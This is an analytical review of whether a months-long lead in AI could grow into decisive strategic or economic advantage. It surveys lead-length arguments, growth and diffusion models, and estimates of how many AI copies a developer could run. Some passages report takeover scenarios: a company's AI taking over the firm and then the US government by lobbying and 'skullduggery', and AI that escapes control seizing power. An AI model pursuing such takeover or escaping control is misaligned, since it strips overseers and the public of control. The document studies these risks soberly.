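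Kokotajlo expects research to speed up much more than leaking and spying, because the people and institutions involved will still be human and will use more or less the same internet. He is not very confident about this, since AI could make spying either easier or harder. In the model, if research goes ten times faster and secrets still take six months to leak, A's lead can reach 330 innovations instead of 33.

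A project that hoards its technology also gives up sales income that it could spend on more research. Kokotajlo thinks investors, a parent company or a government could fund a leader for about five years, and mentions that DeepMind was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Leading developers now spend many billions of dollars a year on computing power, and few backers could pay that much for years without revenue. A developer can sell access to a model without revealing how it made it, but customers can then distil the model. A government that funds a secret project through taxes doesn't need the income from sales.

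### A lead in ideas and a lead in months

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument that he thought none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), written around January 2021, he explains that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. The first is the number of secret ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks. The second is the time the follower needs to get as many ideas as the leader has now.

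He compares the developers to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. This is what happens when all projects share nothing. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, and the time gap shrinks as the cars speed up.

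After a year of perfect secrecy, A is 66 innovations ahead of B. B gets 59 a month, so it would need only about 34 days to add 66. Each month of hoarding has therefore lengthened A's lead by less than three days. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, B can add 66 innovations in a little over three days.

The original argument still fails if the lead is measured in progress instead of time. Suppose the leader is three years ahead when the acceleration begins, which is a tenth of the 30 years' worth of progress that Kokotajlo thinks a takeover requires. If nearly all new progress is public, the lead stays close to a tenth. According to the review, keeping a three-year lead throughout such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

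However, the result depends heavily on the leader's share of the research. The review suggests that a single company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the numerical example, if A makes 47 innovations a month (30% of the total) instead of 10, each month of hoarding adds about three weeks to its lead over B, and after a year B is more than eight months behind. A leader among a few big developers is therefore in a much stronger position than one that does a small part of the world's research.

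The review lists other things that could lengthen a lead. A company in front can lobby for rules that make it harder for others to enter the market. Its known lead attracts talent and investment, and it may get more data because it has more users. Spying, defections and the income a company gives up by keeping its AI to itself could shorten the lead. Kokotajlo offers no new figure to replace his 30%.

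One commenter on the review argued that leaks depend on social processes, which may not speed up with the technology, so secrets would pile up faster than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but was unsure whether it would make up for shrinking leads. He still thought a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

The review also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this will take less and less time as progress accelerates. His doubts were about smaller actors such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that he was picturing a company that gains control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", not one that fights it. This would probably happen after the company's own AI had taken it over. A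 company might also become part of a state project. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, thought any American or Chinese president who understood what such a firm had would probably nationalise it.

### Months that may not be enough

Recent critics of racing doubt that leads in AI last. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that postponing regulation to help a country win the AI race makes sense only if a burst of speed creates a lasting lead. Yet on one public ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% to 1.7% in thirteen months, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment.

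Abiri attributes this to cheaper training methods, published models, security breaches and staff changing jobs. An employment contract can stop researchers from handing over documents, but they take their general know-how to the next employer. Restrictions on chip exports have also pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods.

This is decent evidence about a period when people did most AI research and many companies published their models, but weaker evidence about a leader that keeps its models to itself and has automated its research. Companies can stop publishing, and AI systems doing research do not resign to join a competitor. Abiri also accepts that the gamble could be rational if one year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The article therefore leaves open whether a few months might be enough once progress is much faster.

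*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a slight lead in AI would give an actor power over its rivals. In its example, AI advances through numbered levels, and an actor with level 30 AI might have power over a rival at level 15 but not over one at level 29. Military strength may also depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast even a brilliant AI could produce them.

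The faster AI progresses, the more levels a four-month lead amounts to. An intelligence explosion could in principle put fifteen levels between two developers in that time. *Against racing to AGI* responds that such fast progress would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would gain the advantage. This is a good reason for a country not to race, but it doesn't show that a takeover won't happen, because an AI that escapes control could itself take over.

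The paper also predicts that followers will steal what they cannot develop. On a common five-level scale of security, AI companies are at about level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Kokotajlo's point about human-speed spying applies less to stealing a model's weights than to the slow leaking of ideas, because a spy who copies the weights gets the result of years of secret research at once. The follower can then use the stolen model to work out the rest of the leader's methods, as far as its own chips allow.

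The leader can pull ahead again after a theft, though. In the numerical example, suppose A and B each steal all of the other's secrets once a year. A's lead falls to zero with each theft, then climbs back to 66 innovations before the next. If research is ten times faster and the thefts are still a year apart, the lead climbs to 660. Human-speed spying can therefore fail to contain the lead, even when every theft succeeds, if the leader gains enough between thefts.

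Sabotage avoids this weakness because the follower doesn't need to learn anything from the leader. A cyberattack or missile strike could halt work at a data centre almost immediately, but *Against racing to AGI* argues that states probably could not rely on such threats for long. Few cyberattacks have done severe damage, even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces. If developers improve their security, perhaps with help from AI, missiles may be the only option left, and firing them could lead to nuclear war. A state might also hit the wrong data centre if its rival had hidden the real project. Better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the hardware a secret project needs, so sabotage would probably delay a determined rival but not stop it permanently.

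The threat also works only if the leader believes others would carry it out, which they would do only if they thought the project was dangerous. Hanson similarly argued in 2008 that most people would treat a plan to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war if they took it seriously. He added that if most experts had shared Yudkowsky's fears, governments would probably have regulated AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

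How much time rivals have to act depends on how fast AI progresses, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about. In Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI is never both visible and weak enough for others to destroy. In Christiano's scenario, highly capable AI systems are in public view for years before the most dangerous ones arrive.

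## Economic models of a leader and its followers

A country could in principle dominate the world without attacking anyone, by growing until its rivals no longer mattered. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson works out what this would take. He calls the essay speculative and leaves out war to focus on the economics.

### Growth that speeds up with size

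In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries' economies grow at the same percentage rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. For example, if the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's today, it would still be eight times the size in a century.

Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that automates physical as well as mental work. A country today cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers, but with AGI it could do so by building more chips and robots. The growth rate would then rise as the economy got bigger, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's toy economy. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

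His equation for this kind of growth is Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t), where Y0 is the economy's starting size, t is time and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate is always k times the current size, so an economy twice as big has twice the growth rate.

Suppose k is 0.01, t is in years, and the leader starts at size 2 and the follower at size 1. At first the leader grows 2% a year and the follower 1%. After 40 years their sizes are 10 and 1.67, a ratio of 6. After 49 years they are 100 and 1.96, a ratio of about 51. After 50 years the leader's size becomes infinite, so the equation can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

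The follower reaches every size exactly 50 years after the leader does, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars on the motorway. In Davidson's example of a smaller lead, one economy is 50% larger than another, which puts it about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both economies eventually double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. A four-month lead would amount to seven doublings only if output doubled about every 17 days. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks are plausible at the limits of technology, but nobody expects the economy to start out growing that fast.

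### Trade, supplies and copying

In the bare equation, whichever country starts out largest eventually produces nearly everything. But when countries trade with each other, their growth is closer to that of a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A leader therefore needs to produce more than half of world output before it can cut the others off without being outgrown.

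Davidson thinks AI could give the United States that much. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 72%. The same calculation gives China two thirds. This is a weak precedent, because Britain's rise took 400 years and still left it with less than a tenth of world output. An alliance would start with a larger share. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce just over half of the world's output.

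No country makes everything it needs, however. To make advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still have more than half of what was left, and once economies were doubling every year or even every week, it would soon make up the loss. But in his own equation, an economy cut to a third of its size also grows a third as fast, so it takes about three times as long to reach any much larger size. The loss is small only if the leader can quickly rebuild the missing industries. Davidson thinks it more likely that a leader would separate from the others gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get a deal that preserved its advantage.

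Davidson is most worried by the objection that the leader's technology would spread to its followers. Copying a technology is easier than inventing it, which is one reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. A leader could try to keep its technology secret, but Davidson thinks this might be extremely hard. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved with more inference compute, and Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce.

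Companies in the leading country would also have good reasons to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and AI that can design a better robot is worth much more to somebody who can build the robot. An American AI company might therefore instruct workers in German factories to build the new robots, which would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit.

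Each such sale makes both firms richer, but people in the buyer's country also learn something about the technology. To outgrow the world, the American government would have to ban many sales that would have raised American income. Davidson names two groups that might try this. One is a small group that has seized power with the help of obedient AI and wants to dominate other countries too. The other is a US-led alliance that wants to outgrow authoritarian countries, perhaps by extending today's export controls on AI chips.

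Davidson also considers whether members of such an alliance would fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal parties can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson doesn't find the objection very convincing, because a shared ideology could hold an alliance together and a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away.

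He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether it would make one. This condition is much more demanding than being first. It also makes coups especially important, because a government that answers to its companies and voters would find it hard to impose the necessary trade bans.

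A temporary economic lead could become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it must be captured elsewhere. A country that produced 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's resources, and would keep that share even after other countries caught up technologically. Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could take nearly everything. To do so, it would have to claim the resources first and be able to shut out other countries.

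### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson asks the same question about a single AI company. The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Before losing that monopoly, it would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories and machines, which he values at about $400 trillion.

Suppose the company buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months left. If its robots and factories can double their own number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion. But Davidson estimated that such capital would double about once a year just after AGI. Then the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and it would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion, even if the rest of the world built nothing.

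Davidson judged this outcome plausible but unlikely. He later added that he had started his timeline too early. The company's AI would be far better after a software intelligence explosion than when the company first reached AGI, so its number of robots might double much faster. A company also has an advantage over a country because it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals catch up.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that Davidson overestimated diffusion, and repeated his argument that leaks and spying stay at human speed. He extended the argument to foreign engineers who take the leader's products apart, because whatever they copied would already be obsolete. He also argued that leaks would become rarer, because no human employees would know the important secrets. He thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a lead of years, and perhaps of months, as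 long as nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that the followers would have good AI too. He argued that if AI makes designing a product 100 times faster, it should make copying one at least 100 times faster, because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo accepted this for followers whose AI is as good as the leader's, but said that a follower six months behind could be hopelessly slow. Using the *AI 2027* scenario, he estimated that the leader's AI might speed up research about 100 times as much as the follower's.

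Davidson agreed that a follower might not be able to copy fast enough while software was improving at that rate. But the improvement has to slow down eventually, and the follower would then get AI nearly as good as the leader's. If building robots and factories would still take many years, the follower would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects growth in software and industry to overlap, so the leader would already be far ahead in both.

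They also disagreed about suppliers. Davidson pointed out that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company and wait six months to deal with the next one. Existing companies might therefore capture much of the value that the leader's AI created. Kokotajlo thought a company with superintelligence could get around ASML by buying it, hacking it or hiring its suppliers. By the end, Davidson still thought it unlikely that a single company would outgrow the world, though more plausible than before. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how fast physical industry can double, and neither had direct evidence on that.

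### Three gaps that affect each other

Davidson does not include diffusion in the equation, but raises it afterwards as an objection. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, builds it into the model. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a situation in which a lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

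The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower. It tracks three gaps between them: how good their AI technology is (x), how widely they use it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it on (h). A fourth gap, in income (y), follows from the others. Sytsma measures every gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of leader to follower. A gap of 0 means equality, a gap of 1 means the leader has about 2.7 times as much, and a gap of 4.6 means 100 times as much.

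Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

- Change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(the smaller of z and h)
- Change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger than h)
- Change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) represents the head start. It gives the leader an extra push for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades, after which everything depends on the other terms.

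In the technology equation, λx sets how the current gap affects its own growth. If λx is negative, diffusion shrinks the gap, and a value of −0.14 halves it in about five years. If λx is positive, the gap widens because the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower can. The last term represents learning from use. A bloc that runs more AI gets more data and experience, and β sets how much these improve its technology. The equation uses the smaller of z and h because only AI that is running contributes to this learning.

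In the deployment equation, ρ sets how strongly better technology encourages wider use. In the simulations, λz is always negative because followers imitate the leader and the leader's market fills up. The τ term applies only when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, and it pulls deployment back towards that limit.

In the hardware equation, μ sets how much of the leader's extra income goes into chips, data centres and power. λh is negative because other countries build capacity too.

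The income gap is x + z when hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to higher productivity. When investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open, but slow investment cannot close a technology gap that is already growing by itself.

A positive λx is enough to make the gaps grow. They can also grow when λx is negative, if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough. With plentiful hardware, this happens when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz, where β × ρ is the strength of the loop in which better AI gets more use and more use makes AI better, and λx × λz is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps.

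In one of Sytsma's examples, λx, λz and λh are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The loop's strength is 0.08, above the threshold of 0.0225, so the leader would pull away if it had enough hardware. When hardware is scarce, extra income has to buy chips before the leader can use more AI, and the condition for growth becomes β × μ > λx × (λh + μ). In the example, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.015, so the gap slowly closes. A shortage of chips can therefore restrain a leader, but only if the leader doesn't spend too much of its income on ending the shortage.

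### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years. The table gives the share of runs in which the gaps tended to close, and the share in which the leader's income became 100 times the follower's.

| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
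|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

A 100-fold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. In the remaining runs, the gap tended to widen but stayed below 100-fold, and the leader's final income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

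Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends mainly on the feedbacks. A longer head start only gives them a larger initial lead to act on. Making the head start eight times as long raises the share of runs with 100-fold gaps from about 42% to about 60%, but hardly changes the share in which the gaps close.

Technology growth was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, or 96%. In another 80, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two runs reached it purely through the loop between technology and deployment, because a leader that keeps expanding its use of AI soon runs short of chips.

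In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years when advances in technology speed up further advances, and about 14.5 years when they do not. The fastest runs took about three years. In most runs, rivals would therefore have years to notice and respond, far longer than in Kokotajlo's scenario.

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could stop the leader. In these tests, the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own and keeps acting until the run ends. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Each policy comes in three strengths. The table shows how often each version prevented a 100-fold gap in runs that would otherwise have reached one.

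| Policy and strength | Technology feeds itself | Technology does not feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When technological growth is self-reinforcing, even strong denial delays the 100-fold gap by little more than a year on average. It works about a quarter of the time, though, if it begins while the gap is still small. Sytsma concludes that followers do better by acting early than by acting forcefully later.

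The policies fail in the middle column partly because they are small. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx ranges from 0 to 0.5 in the self-reinforcing runs, so the cut would make it negative in only 12% of such draws. A policy that deprived the leader of most of its chips might lower λx much more, so the table doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is nearly unstoppable. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. The model also assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income still controls something the leader needs.

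### Where the large numbers come from

The shares in the first table depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx, though they look like probabilities and Sytsma's shorter article takes them as evidence that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". Sytsma draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62% of the runs. Within the ranges used for the other parameters, a positive λx always makes the gaps tend to grow, so those runs were bound to diverge from the start.

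The results are more informative when the runs are separated by the sign of λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, only 82 did, or about 5%. Readers can combine these rates with their own estimate of the chance that AI progress will feed on itself in this way. An estimate of 50% implies about a 42% chance of a 100-fold gap, and an estimate of 10% implies about 13%.

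These figures still use the rest of Sytsma's ranges, some of which have very little evidence behind them. The strength of learning from use (β) and the effect of better technology on deployment (ρ) both range from 0 to 1, and Sytsma says neither has an empirical precedent. The report describes its results as structural patterns, not forecasts.

The upper limit of 0.50 for λx comes from work on the effects of AI automating AI research. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that developers could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That could set off an intelligence explosion through software improvements alone. Diminishing returns could prevent it, since the easiest improvements come first and each new one takes more effort.

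Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Software has probably improved faster. In their model, the feedback therefore outweighs the diminishing returns, and progress keeps accelerating even with a fixed number of chips. AI could then become dramatically more capable within months. The two main obstacles they see are the limited number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run and the months it takes to train each new model. More efficient algorithms could ease both.

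*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* objects that this line of research rests on flawed data and models. The predictions depend heavily on the return to research, which is how much more efficient software becomes when research effort doubles. If efficiency also doubles, the return is 1. Small errors in measuring past effort or progress can move an estimate across 1, which changes whether the models predict that progress will accelerate or fade.

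Sytsma takes two figures from Eth and Davidson. Recent software progress is worth a doubling of computing power every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Automating research might make this three to six times faster. Using a factor of four, the extra speed is three times the present rate. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for a bloc's technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap between the blocs after diffusion. The calculation is

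0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53,

which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

The first number, 0.25, is an assumption about how much of a leader's progress its rivals fail to copy, which is the point in dispute. If only 5% of the speed-up survives diffusion, the upper limit falls to about 0.11, and about 26% of draws would be positive with the lower limit still at −0.30. If half survives, the upper limit rises to 1.05, and about 78% of draws would be positive.

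The size of λx matters as well as its sign. With deployment and hardware left out, a leader whose technology starts out 65% better than the follower's gains a 100-fold lead in about 21 years if λx is 0.105, about four years if it is 0.525, and about two years if it is 1.05. Readers who disagree about whether secrets leak quickly can therefore put their own figures into the same model and get opposite results.

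### A growth rate used as a feedback

A more basic problem is that Sytsma uses the 0.53 as λx, which the technology equation multiplies by the size of the existing gap. The 0.53 is an estimate of how much faster the leader's technology grows than the follower's, in logarithmic units per year, so it should enter the equation as a fixed amount added each year, like the head start φ.

The two uses agree only when the gap equals 1. When the leader's technology is 10% better, the gap is about 0.1 and the feedback adds only 0.05 a year, a tenth of the calculated amount. When the leader's technology is 100 times better, the feedback adds 2.4 a year, more than four times the calculated amount. The model therefore understates the effect of automated research on small leads and overstates it on large ones.

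The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. A fixed push of 0.53 a year would produce a 100-fold technology gap in just under nine years if the follower never automated its own. But if the follower did so after two years, the push would end with the leader's technology not quite three times as good as the follower's, and diffusion could then start to close the gap. If λx is positive, however, the gap keeps growing whatever the follower achieves.

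λx could still be positive. An intelligence explosion is the kind of feedback that a positive λx describes. But estimating the size of λx requires knowing how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and this can't be worked out from the total speed-up that automating research provides.

A constant positive λx also leads to absurd results if it operates for long. If the leader's technology starts out 65% better, a λx of 0.5 on its own would make it better by a factor with almost 4,800 digits after 20 years. Sytsma notes that catching up might get easier as the gap grows. The gap would then settle at some very large but finite size, and a lead would grow by itself in fewer situations. The model is therefore more useful for showing which feedbacks could make a lead grow than for estimating how large the lead would become.

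### Actors the models leave out

Davidson's first objection depends on who trades with whom, but Sytsma's model has no third countries or alliances. In the model, a follower cannot pool its chips or markets with anyone else, and a neutral country cannot sell the same technology to both sides. Some of the factors the model leaves out could instead favour the leader, since a richer bloc might attract skilled migrants and new allies.

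Neither model includes military force. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised this objection with Davidson. The American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that a country with such an enormous economic advantage would probably also develop the technology to disable its enemy's nuclear weapons eventually. He may be right, but the takeover would then depend on that technology, and the growth models don't predict when it would arrive. Force could also help the follower, which might attack long before the gap reached 100-fold.

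Both models also assume that AI does what its owners want, which Sytsma states as a condition of the results. If misaligned AI took over, the income gap between two blocs would be irrelevant, since copies of the same AI might be running in both.

Finally, Sytsma treats each bloc as a single actor, but several developers compete inside the United States and inside China, and Davidson expects such competition to spread technology abroad. The model therefore leaves out a company that is four months ahead of its nearest domestic rival. That company's executives could try to seize power in their own country even if there were no gap between the blocs.

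## Estimates and experiments on running many copies

What a company can do with a four-month lead depends on how many copies of its AI its chips can run in that time and how much work each additional copy adds.

### How many copies one developer could run

Estimates range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions, partly because they count different things. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many people it would take to do the work OpenAI's chips could do by running GPT-5, counting only tasks GPT-5 could do.

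The calculation begins with tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI had perhaps 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, enough for about 10^25 operations a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so OpenAI could process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage figures give a total within that range. ChatGPT handles about 4 billion messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, and businesses that build on the model add a quarter as much again, which brings the total to 20 trillion tokens, close to the 19 trillion that Epoch AI used.

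People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour working day, so 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thinking by 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought. On software tasks from the evaluator METR, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour a person would need. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two measures into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

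Comparing the same chips with human brains gives a much smaller estimate. If a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 10^25 operations a day is equivalent to about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only 70 times 100,000. The gap is several hundred times only when the brain-based figure is compared with the unadjusted 80 million.

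The two methods assume very different amounts of computation per thought. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks about eight tokens a second, so a brain performs around 120 trillion operations per token. GPT-5 needs 200 to 1,200 times fewer. It may be more efficient, but much of what a brain does, such as seeing and moving, never turns into words, and a token of human thought may also represent more than a model's token. On METR's tasks, GPT-5 needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in the same working time, which suggests that this difference between tokens explains at least part of the gap.

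Seven million workers would add little to the world's workforce but a great deal to AI research, since the frontier developers together employ only about 10,000 people by Epoch AI's rough count. GPT-5 could not do most of those people's jobs, so the estimate is better read as the number of AI workers the chips could run once a model can do those jobs.

These "workers" also differ from the copies in Erdil and Besiroglu's work, which need a few dozen chips each. At 30 chips per copy, OpenAI's 480,000 chips would run only 16,000 copies. This is compatible with forecasts in the millions because those forecasts usually count each task as a copy, and a model loaded onto a group of chips can work on hundreds of separate tasks at once.

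Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, illustrates why a developer cannot run the largest number of copies at the highest speed. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes of memory in compact form. Dean imagines a specialised 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes, which could hold the model and the working memory for about 440 tasks. A thousand such chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each. If the developer instead spread each model over ten chips and gave it only ten tasks, the same thousand chips could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. Each copy would be thirty times as fast, but total output would fall to about a fifteenth.

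Dean forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. The forecast's detailed table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 32 times human speed by the same measure, which is less than half as much total work. Both versions assume that AI research has already shrunk the best model to a fifth of its earlier size. For the first quarter of 2027, before most of that progress, the table lists 300,000 copies at about 17 times human speed. The larger numbers therefore depend partly on an intelligence explosion, so they aren't independent evidence that one will happen.

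Holden Karnofsky's estimate is much higher. In his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argued that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The number of copies depends on how much computation training takes compared with running the model. If each copy needed 10^15 operations a second, running 300 million of them for a year would take about 10^31 operations, around 500 times the largest training run in Dean's forecast. If a model reached human level with much less training, its owner could run far fewer copies.

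### Fewer and more expensive copies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Models can often solve harder problems by reasoning for longer, which uses more inference compute. The first AI to match top human experts might therefore do so only at a high cost per task.

In a rough example, Greenblatt starts with OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute, about $5 billion, or $570,000 an hour. If spending triples every year, it reaches about $15 million an hour after three years. Suppose a top expert costs $300 an hour and the AI costs ten times as much for the same work. The company could then afford the equivalent of 5,000 experts working at once. Because AI can work around the clock, about four times as many hours as a person, this equals 20,000 experts working normal hours.

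The spending assumption has held up well so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.6 million an hour, close to the $5.1 million that Greenblatt's growth rate implies for a leading company in 2026. The tenfold cost is just an assumption.

Twenty thousand top experts could still transform AI research, but they could not staff an army or a government. Greenblatt also expects the shortage to be brief. After a year and a half of progress, GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps roughly as capable, so the cost fell about 20-fold per year. With AI speeding up research, the cost might fall 50-fold in a year, and the company would then have the equivalent of a million top experts. In the discussion below the post, Greenblatt says the shortage might last three months or less. That would require much faster progress, because at a 50-fold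 yearly rate the company would go from 20,000 experts to only about 53,000 in three months.

By the time expert-level AI is abundant, its developer may also be able to run a few far better copies at high cost. A leading developer could then have an advantage in quality that a count of human equivalents would not measure.

| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Top experts matched when AI first reaches their level, with compute spending of about 2027 | 20,000 |
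| Epoch AI, from brains | Brains that perform as many operations as OpenAI's chips in 2025 | 100,000 |
| Dean | Copies doing research at 50 times human speed in late 2027 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI, from tokens | People who could do the work of GPT-5 at OpenAI in 2025 | 7 million |
| Karnofsky | Copies that the training compute could run for a year | Several hundred million |

### What teams of agents gain

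Researchers have tested whether twice as many copies do twice as much work by using teams of AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal. Most teams fall well short of that, and some do worse than a single agent.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team types. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that never communicate, agents that all talk to each other, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table compares the worst and best kinds of team with a single agent.

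| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing real software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to split among agents because they can look into different sources at the same time. Minecraft tasks are harder to split because each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, arrange the materials and make the object in three moves, while a team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

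Adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, though the statistical model behind this finding explains only about 37% of the variation in results. Stronger AI models will pass this threshold on more tasks, but people will also give them harder ones.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each team member had less to work with. This is a fair test of how to use a fixed number of chips, but it doesn't measure what a developer gains by running more copies on idle chips. A team that does worse than a single agent on the same budget might outperform it with a larger one.

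Studies that let the total budget grow still find that returns fall quickly when agents answer the same question and vote or debate. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes earlier work in which most of the gain came from the first three to five agents, though simple voting brought modest improvements up to 40 agents. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that the gain from each additional identical copy soon drops towards zero.

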